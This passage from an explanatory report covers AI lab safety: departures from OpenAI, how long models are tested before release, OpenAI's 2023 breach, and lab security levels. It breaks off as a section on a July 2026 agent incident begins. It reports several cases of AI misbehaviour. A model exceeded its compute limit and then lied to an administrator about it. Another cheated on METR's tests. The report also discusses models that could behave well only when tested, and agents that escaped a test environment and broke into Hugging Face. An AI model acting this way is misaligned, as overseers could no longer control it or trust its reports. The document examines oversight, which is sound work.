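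Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to adopt the kind of layered safeguards that nuclear plants and airlines use, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster.

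Robinson wrote in his essay that in all his time at OpenAI, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or stopping reactors from melting down. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, includes this in its long retelling of the essay, along with his two proposals. He wanted companies to borrow from industries that already know how to run dangerous systems and, before building much stronger models, to develop a science of making models behave well when nobody is watching. He expected the pressure for this to come from outside, because people inside were too rushed to consider large changes.

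OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A company that does this can still have the weakness Robinson describes, because pausing after something has gone wrong is part of trial and error.

Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His complaint is that OpenAI falls short of what other hazardous industries already do, which supports the charge that the company is careless by an ordinary standard. It gives less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that even an AI company run like a nuclear plant would fail. Robinson proposed better practice, evidently because he thinks it would help.

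### The reasons leavers gave

Lists of departures usually give only names and dates, which makes very different cases look alike. Sorted by the main reason that each person gave, or that OpenAI gave in the case of a dismissal, the best-known ones look like this:

| Main reason | People | What they or the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Adler, Coxon, Robinson | Companies are moving faster than they can make AI safe |
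| Resources | Leike | His team struggled to get computing power |
| Trust and honesty | Kokotajlo | He had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would handle AGI responsibly |
| Work elsewhere | Sutskever, Brundage, John Schulman | They wanted to start a company, do independent research or return to hands-on work |
| Dismissal | Korbak, Wang, Balesni, Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI alleged that they had mishandled information |
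| Other objections | Hitzig, Kalinowski | Advertising and military work |

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, appears in many lists of people who gave up on its safety work because he moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. But he wrote when he left that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment, and that he was not leaving for lack of support. He may have been polite, but critics who cite his departure as evidence against OpenAI have to discount the only account he gave of it.

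Leike's complaint is the strongest in the table because he led the team, he alleged something specific, and other people separately told Kahn the same thing. Most of the others in the table gave opinions about the risk or the leaders. Their informed opinions are worth having, but many informed people at the companies have different ones.

### How many left, and how many stayed

Kokotajlo's estimate is the only published count of a safety group's losses. He told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 remained. Goldman's report, *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), also names several of the people who left. Kokotajlo, who had left in April, could not speak to everyone's reasons, but he described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

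SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of technology workers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic keeps about 80 percent of its employees for two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. These figures cover all staff, so they cannot show how many safety researchers any company kept. They do suggest that OpenAI loses about a third of its employees in two years, whereas Kokotajlo's group of 30 lost nearly half within months. The 2024 departures were therefore probably more than ordinary turnover, although in a group that small, a few friends leaving together could change the percentage a lot.

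Counting only departures also makes a safety team appear to shrink, even if it is hiring. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Balesni came from Apollo Research, which he helped found and which tests models for deception, and Wang came in 2025 from the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI was still attracting people with good alternatives after it closed the Superalignment team.

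Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Moving to a rival gives someone a financial reason to think badly of their old company. It also suggests they believe that one company can be safer than another and that the difference is worth moving for. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that every such project ends in catastrophe would have little reason to move between them.

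Coxon gave up his equity, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his. Some readers of Robinson's essay complained online that others who left may have discovered their doubts only after selling enough shares to live on. These readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That would help, though people who made money from their shares can still be telling the truth. Employees who stay have a larger conflict of interest, because the value of their shares depends on the company's success. Kokotajlo warned that staff naturally come to see winning the race as good for humanity when they have incentives to think so.

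People who worry about AI are more likely than others to join a safety team, and the most worried members are more likely to quit and explain why. Even a careful company would therefore produce some alarming resignations. The usual way to correct for this is to ask those who stayed, but few of them would answer under their own names until recently, and this had begun to change by 2026. Besides Hubinger and Marks at Anthropic, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Korbak and colleagues. So many signatures make it hard to dismiss concern about the speed of development as the view of a few people with a grievance. They also show that hundreds of OpenAI employees thought they could raise the subject and keep their jobs, at least before the October dismissals.

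## How long models are tested before release

William Saunders, an engineer who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work by staff trying to meet launch dates, according to the Sun Journal. Outsiders can check this complaint more easily than most because companies and testers sometimes publish when testing began and ended. Pessimists often note that OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, but two years later some testers had only days with o3, a much more capable model.

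### Reported testing times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the published figures for outside testers up to April 2026. Miclchen used Claude to collect the figures, then spot-checked and corrected them. The list leaves out models with no published figure, so it may not represent the industry. Most of the right-hand column below comes from this list, and the figures for OpenAI's own staff come from press reports. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. A dash means no figure.

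| Model and release | Inside the company | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | More than 50 experts; recruiting began in August 2022 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the tests of catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, over about ten weeks before launch and six weeks after |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | – | METR: six days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | – | METR: about a week |
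| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | – | METR: seven days |
| o3, April 2025 | "Just days" for some staff | Under a week for some; three weeks for METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | – | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | – | UK AISI: a week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | – | METR: two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | – | UK AISI: eight days; CAISI: one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | UK AISI: three working days; CAISI: one week |
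| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | – | SecureBio: eight days |

Outside testers' time did not fall steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The large drop came immediately after GPT-4, and part of it is due to differences in what is counted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that training ended in August 2022 and that the company tested the model, trained it further and fixed problems from then until launch. OpenAI did not state how long each outside expert had access. OpenAI staff red teamed the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, though they had tested several similar versions earlier. Counting only the days with the finished model might put GPT-4 in the same range as its successors.

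GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May and invited staff to a launch party before the framework's tests had begun. One person told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal reprinted, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough for the tests, though he admitted that the schedule had been squeezed. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

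Because of the rehearsals, the one week understates the work. The fallback was a real precaution, but it also meant that OpenAI expected to launch something in May whatever the tests found. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and promised more time in future.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes much longer testing by outside red teamers, from early March to late June. They worked in four phases, growing from 10 people on an early version to 65 on the final candidates. Much of this work concerned the model's voice output, which could, for instance, imitate the user without being asked. OpenAI held back some multimedia features after the launch to keep testing them, so most of the work on those features came before their release.

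### The Financial Times report and METR's time with o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes the newspaper's eight sources as OpenAI staff or outside testers. They also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer people and resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who knew about the testing of o3 said OpenAI had tested more carefully when the technology mattered less, and called the new pace "a recipe for disaster".

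OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, a few days later. METR published its own report the same day, and Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time". METR reported that it had three weeks, while OpenAI reported 15 days in the system card. The two figures match if OpenAI counted working days.

METR's remark soon became part of the story about shrinking testing times. TechCrunch then clarified that METR had not meant it had less time with o3 than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. The correction appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. Three weeks is one of the longest periods in the table. The eight people may still be right about their own work, since testers get different amounts of time and a company can rush its own staff while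 giving METR longer.

### What testers do with the time

Testers usually start with questions and tasks they already have, and software marks many of the answers. The security company Pattern Labs set o3 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Other testers look for bad behaviour. Apollo Research gave a model 100 computing credits for a task and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit.

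Results like these can come within days. Finding the limits of a model's abilities takes much longer, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability or only the right tools. Testers therefore build software that lets the model use tools and work in steps, and they try different instructions. METR had used only simple software of this kind with o3 and expected that more effort would raise the model's scores. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat the ones that failed.

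A company can also test for biological weapons risk by training a copy of the model on specialist material to see how much help a determined user might get from it. This takes custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such training only with older, less capable models, although it had committed to specialized tests for this kind of misuse. OpenAI replied that no standard required the procedure, that it followed best practice, and that it published its methods.

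According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The person did not specify the capabilities, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were. The claim is plausible because OpenAI's testers started with guesses about the riskiest areas and adjusted as they learned. But in 2022 they also had to invent many of the tests, which later testers could reuse, so finding the same capabilities now may take less than two months.

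New kinds of danger still need new tests. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

### Earlier versions and finished models

Outside testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Further training can then add abilities or weaken safeguards, so the public gets a model that nobody has tested. A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that releasing a model different from the one tested was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

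OpenAI's practice varied by model. METR got an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. For o3, OpenAI gave some outside testers both early versions and the final candidates, but METR evaluated earlier ones. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported results from near-final versions and warned that the public model's results might differ.

The version of a model tested before release can differ a good deal from the version the public gets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests of reasoning, found that the released o3 scored far below the preview version it had tested earlier, The Decoder reported. Because the released model was weaker, a danger test on the preview would have erred on the side of caution, but a future model might be stronger at release than when it was tested.

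A demand for longer testing can conflict with a demand to test the finished model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a month of testing that the testers' version no longer represents the released one. A company can satisfy both demands only by finishing the model, testing it unchanged for a month and then releasing it. A month's delay is a serious disadvantage for a company racing its competitors, so its willingness to wait is better evidence of its priorities than the total length of testing.

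### Late and missing reports

Outsiders usually learn about a company's tests from the system card, which the company sometimes publishes after releasing the model, or never publishes. OpenAI dated the GPT-4o system card 8 August 2024, twelve weeks after the model's launch. Three releases in 2025 drew more criticism.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company told TechCrunch that it had tested the model, that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release. By then anyone with a free Google account could use the model, so the experimental label had done little to limit access.

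OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. It later published some safety scores. OpenAI's reasoning is fair for dangerous abilities, since o3 was stronger and came with a full card two days later. It is weaker for behaviour, because the GPT-4o update that flattered users behaved much worse than the version before it without being much more capable.

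xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published nothing about safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A model card dated 20 August eventually gave results. xAI may well have done the tests before the launch, but for six weeks the public had only an adviser's word for it.

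In 2025 the companies had made only voluntary promises to report their tests, though California has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks. When a card came out late, customers and critics could not examine the results in time to influence the release, but the delay doesn't prove that the testing itself was late or careless.

### An illustration of discovery time

Some simple arithmetic shows what a shorter test might miss. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Suppose that a flaw takes testers 60 days to find on average, and that if they haven't found it yet, they are equally likely to find it on any given day. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60):

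| Time spent testing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| One week | 11 percent |
| Three weeks | 30 percent |
| Four weeks (20 working days) | 37 percent |
| Six months | 95 percent |

On these assumptions, testers who would almost certainly find the flaw in six months would probably miss it in one week. Even with six months, if the model had ten such flaws, independent of one another, testers would have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

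Some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose instead that half of them take an average of 5 days to find and the other half 115, which keeps the overall average at 60. A week of testing would find 41 percent of the flaws, almost four times as many as before, but six months would find only 90 percent. The first week would catch most of the easy flaws and very few of the hard ones, which fits what Charnock and colleagues say about obvious weaknesses.

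OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient, mainly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, then head of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If automation made discovery ten times as fast, a week of testing would have a 69 percent chance of finding a flaw that otherwise takes 60 days on average to find. Successive models also share many traits, so testers who know how the last one misbehaved can look for the same behavior on the first day. Both effects could justify much shorter testing than GPT-4 had.

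But automated tests find only the problems someone has thought to test for. OpenAI's defence therefore works well for known problems but poorly for new ones, which are what worry people about more capable models. It also doesn't address the complaint that the tests had become less thorough.

Companies also learn about flaws after release. Hundreds of millions of users can find a common flaw within hours, and a company can release a model in stages to learn from a smaller group first, or monitor how people use it. This makes a short test before release easier to defend when the company can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering update, but not when it has published the weights. Monitoring also wouldn't help the victims of an attack that a model had already made possible.

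Some flaws could escape testing however long it lasts. If a model can recognize a test and behaves well only during it, the daily chance of discovering the flaw may be close to zero, so six months of testing would reveal little more than a week would. This possibility is central to the pessimists' case.

### Government and outside access in 2026

Governments now test some models before release. In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, reported on a joint evaluation of a version of o1, covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. By early 2026 UK AISI and CAISI, which had taken over the American work, were testing Anthropic's models before release, although UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic admitted that it had given testers "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous autumn.

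*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the two governments' tests as examples of unusually deep access. It also notes that outside access depends on the developer's choice and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Of the periods in the table since the EU published the code in July 2025, only METR's with GPT-5 might meet that standard. METR received its first version of the model exactly 20 working days before release but may not have kept access until then, and it spent three weeks on the evaluation. Other testers may have had longer periods that were not made public.

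### Days, access and the power to delay

METR spent three weeks testing each of o3 and GPT-5, but learned much more from the GPT-5 test. For that test, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading and let METR examine the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the checklist made METR more confident in the results, and the reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*) that the wider access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

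Good access has limits too. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR counted the cheating:

- 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
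- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Running the same test for more days would not have settled which count was right. METR still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

METR was somewhat reassured by seeing the cheating, because a company that can detect open misbehaviour can probably detect worse. But it said a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model could have learned to hide them. Checking for this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide. OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR's conclusions where they relied on private information, although METR says it changed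 none of them at the company's request.

METR has since focused more on what happens inside companies. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let METR study incidents involving their internal AI agents and whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught. METR carried out risk assessment exercises in February and March 2026 and again from August to October, while continuing to evaluate individual models. Staff often use a model before the public does, so a test just before launch comes late if the danger is that the model might act against its developer.

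Calendar time is therefore a poor way to rank companies. It would put Anthropic, which observers often praise for its caution, behind OpenAI, because UK AISI's three days are the shortest period in the table. It also treats three weeks with a checkpoint and three weeks with full access as equal. But a very short period is some evidence of a lack of care, because testers can do little new work and the company has little chance to act on what they find. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it on 12 September. A serious finding on the last day would have left OpenAI three days to repair the model or postpone the launch. Companies have sometimes delayed or cancelled releases after bad results, and a record of doing so is better evidence of care than the length of testing.

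## OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the dispute over lab security

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024. Critics say that OpenAI's defences were weak, that it hid the breach, and that it later punished an employee who had warned about security. OpenAI's failure to tell the public is much better documented than the other two claims.

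### What the hacker took

The Times report, which Malaysia's The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the breach. According to the report, the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the weights were apparently safe.

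Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. Some employees feared that if one person could get in, China might too.

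SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) called the breach relatively insignificant, but only on the assumption that it was no worse than OpenAI had told its employees, which outsiders cannot check. Outsiders also don't know what the stolen discussions said, and design knowledge can be very valuable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study for the American research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that steals such methods could skip years of work. Methods are also harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, chats and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on.

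### Silence by the standards of 2023

OpenAI probably broke no disclosure law. California and other states required companies to notify people whose personal information had been exposed, but OpenAI said the hacker took no customer information. A federal rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, but it took effect only in December 2023, and OpenAI was privately owned. No general American law required companies to report stolen trade secrets to the FBI.

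OpenAI handled a leak of customer data differently. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2 percent of paying subscribers. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation within four days. So the company was willing to admit an embarrassing failure when it affected customers, as many software companies are.

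Some technology companies have disclosed more than OpenAI did. In February 2023 Reddit told its users that an intruder had copied internal documents and code, four days after it found out. Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property the month before. LastPass, which stores people's passwords, announced in August 2022 that someone had taken source code and technical information. The intruder later used that material to access customers' stored data, so a theft of purely internal documents can lead to a theft of customer data.

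These comparisons may make disclosure look more normal than it is, because they can't include companies that kept their breaches secret. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for an earlier report on protecting model weights. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states never became public. OpenAI's decision not to tell the public was lawful and may have been common.

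OpenAI's silence towards the government is harder to defend. The FBI could have checked the company's belief that the hacker was acting alone, and a confidential report would not have revealed any weakness to other hackers. In May 2023, a month after the staff meeting, Altman urged the US Senate to have the government license the most powerful AI models. The senators would have had good reason to want to know that his company had recently lost technical secrets.

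### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The employee who gave the warning was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team. In June 2024, a month before the Times report, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its weights or most important methods. He showed it to some colleagues and leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says that the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, that the leaders were very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him a formal warning. According to him, someone in that department also told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

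The Times took this incident to be the forum breach, but the dates don't fit well. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, three months after it told staff about the breach, and Aschenbrenner was one of the team's first members. He may have joined the company before the announcement, or he may have been describing another serious incident, about which the public knows almost nothing.

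OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered this already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for Superalignment. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than giving him a warning because he had already been warned over the memo.

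An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". Transformer had asked the company for comment a month earlier for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but got no reply. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cites a third account, a report in The Information that OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking to journalists.

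SecurityWeek thought the memo was the likelier reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, concluded that the company treated raising any concern as a threat. Both relied heavily on what Aschenbrenner told Patel. He turned down nearly a million dollars in equity so he could speak freely, which makes him more credible, although the publicity also helped the hedge fund he started that year. People who worked with him disagree about how careful he was. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, found two people who said they had heard him tell the head of another AI company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the company head both deny it, and it was not the reason for his dismissal.

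Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that the alleged leak was the official reason for his firing. They disagree about whether he would have kept his job without the memo, and only OpenAI's internal records could settle that. OpenAI has disputed his account in general terms, but in the replies that the Times and Goldman quote, it does not deny that human resources warned him for writing to the board. If it did, that was wrong even if he also leaked something, because the directors depended on employees to tell them what the company's leaders did not.

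Anthropic has since written rules for a similar situation. The change log on its Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2023) includes an expanded policy against retaliation from February 2026. The expanded policy gives staff more ways to report that the company is breaking its own safety rules.

### Why stolen weights undo other safeguards

A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a version that behaves badly. All of this depends on the company having the only copies of the model's weights. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took $78 million worth of computing power, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the expense and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. In *Security*,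 a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) says a thief can also remove the safety training, as people can with published weights.

Pessimists draw a stronger conclusion. Yudkowsky's 2017 list rests on the view that a single leak of an AGI would be fatal. RAND instead treats model weights as a possible national security problem whose seriousness depends on what the model can do.

The harm that a stolen model could do has grown quickly. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in the Times report of July 2024 that the theft of the company's latest model would probably not do great harm to society. Anthropic (2026) writes in its safety roadmap that its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Defences that were good enough for OpenAI's models in early 2023 would not be good enough for these.

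### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably withstand. For each level, it lists the minimum defences it thinks a company would need, including all those listed for lower levels.

| Level | What it should withstand | Who that includes | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who pick targets at random | Logins that need more than a password; basic staff training |
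| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Weights only on servers, with every copy tracked; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard |
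| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same agencies when they spare no effort on one target | Possibly no outside connections at all; help from government |

The last row's defences come partly from Thiergart, who expects SL5 to need cooperation across the industry and with the government. RAND's experts largely agreed about what ordinary criminals can do but much less about what states can do, so the upper levels are more speculative. A company could also adopt every defence on a list and still be vulnerable. RAND offers the lists as a starting point for security teams rather than a standard to pass.

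Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade for security, which also concerns theft by major governments, corresponds to about SL4. The forum breach does not show where OpenAI falls on this scale, because the levels concern the security of model weights and the hacker did not get near them. It shows only that an intruder, possibly working alone, could read what OpenAI's researchers wrote to each other.

### Where the companies stand

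Companies do not publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun some of the work for SL4 and that some companies were much further behind, but she did not name any. She helps lead a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible within three years. That gives her a reason to stress how much work remains, but it also brings her into contact with the companies' security staff.

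If she was right, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably have stolen the weights of any leading model in 2025. SL5 was still a plan a year later, when the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centers, was in its first version. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5.

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times in 2024 that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had also just appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. Whether these steps were enough was still disputed two years later, when Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* debated how seriously the company had taken security before its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

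### Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic has published more about its security than most companies, so critics have had more to examine. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It adopted them as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed them. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve any access to the model's weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are enormous, a slow transfer gives the company time to notice a theft.

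Eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed a footnote in its policy. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated insiders", a group that included any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor.

Critics replied that the group might include a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not said how many people had such access. They also argued that outside hackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees may not be able to stop organized criminals. And they suspected that Anthropic had lowered its standard because it could not meet the old one in time. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard. The critics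 acknowledged that Anthropic logs its changes publicly and that most other companies' policies were worse.

RAND's SL3 explicitly covers disgruntled employees, so the revised standard requires less protection against insiders than SL3, though it covers roughly the same outside attackers. The change may have been reasonable for a model whose main danger was helping amateurs make weapons, because they would not usually get the model by recruiting an Anthropic engineer. The timing is still a bad sign, because a safety framework is supposed to hold a company to decisions made before the pressure of a launch, and Anthropic revised this one in the final days before launch.

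In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version tied required security measures to a model's abilities. The new one keeps the ASL-3 protections. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it also recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic's own further improvements are now goals in a published roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

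The company has met some of these goals. It had planned to examine by May 2026 how its work would run under extreme security, but postponed this to September so that staff could concentrate on more immediate improvements. By October it had built a prototype, though it had spent little effort on the physical security that such a system would need, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). Its largest security goal, a broad strengthening of its internal systems, has a target date of July 2027. Yet according to the roadmap, AI could plausibly do the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Anthropic hopes to finish early, but on its current schedule, models that capable could arrive before the defences meant to protect them from theft.

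### Known leaks and thefts

Thiergart's example of weak security was Google, which many people in the industry regard as a leader in the field. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than 500 documents about chip design, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

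By 2024 RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked irretrievably. The first was Meta's LLaMA. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

Companies have been quicker to admit some recent failures. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that a hacker had taken some of their names and email addresses from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. Mixpanel had given OpenAI the details a day earlier. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and confirmed the mistake the same day. But the law usually requires companies to disclose thefts of customer data, and outsiders had already found Anthropic's code, so neither company had much chance to hide what happened. Disclosing a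 breach like OpenAI's in 2023 would still be largely voluntary under some of the newer proposals. Anthropic (2026), a June proposal for legislation, lists the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, but that item would not have covered a stolen discussion among researchers.

In nearly all of these cases except Mixpanel, the material got out through someone who had permission to see it. This supports the critics of Anthropic's footnote, which partly excludes insiders. But employees and customers are easier to catch than foreign intelligence services. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced hackers go undiscovered for years, so the lack of a publicly known theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened.

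## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, but some staff had seen warning signs weeks before. How the company handled those signs is better evidence of how careful it was than anything the agents did.

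### From the first signs to the admission

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the contact on 17 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
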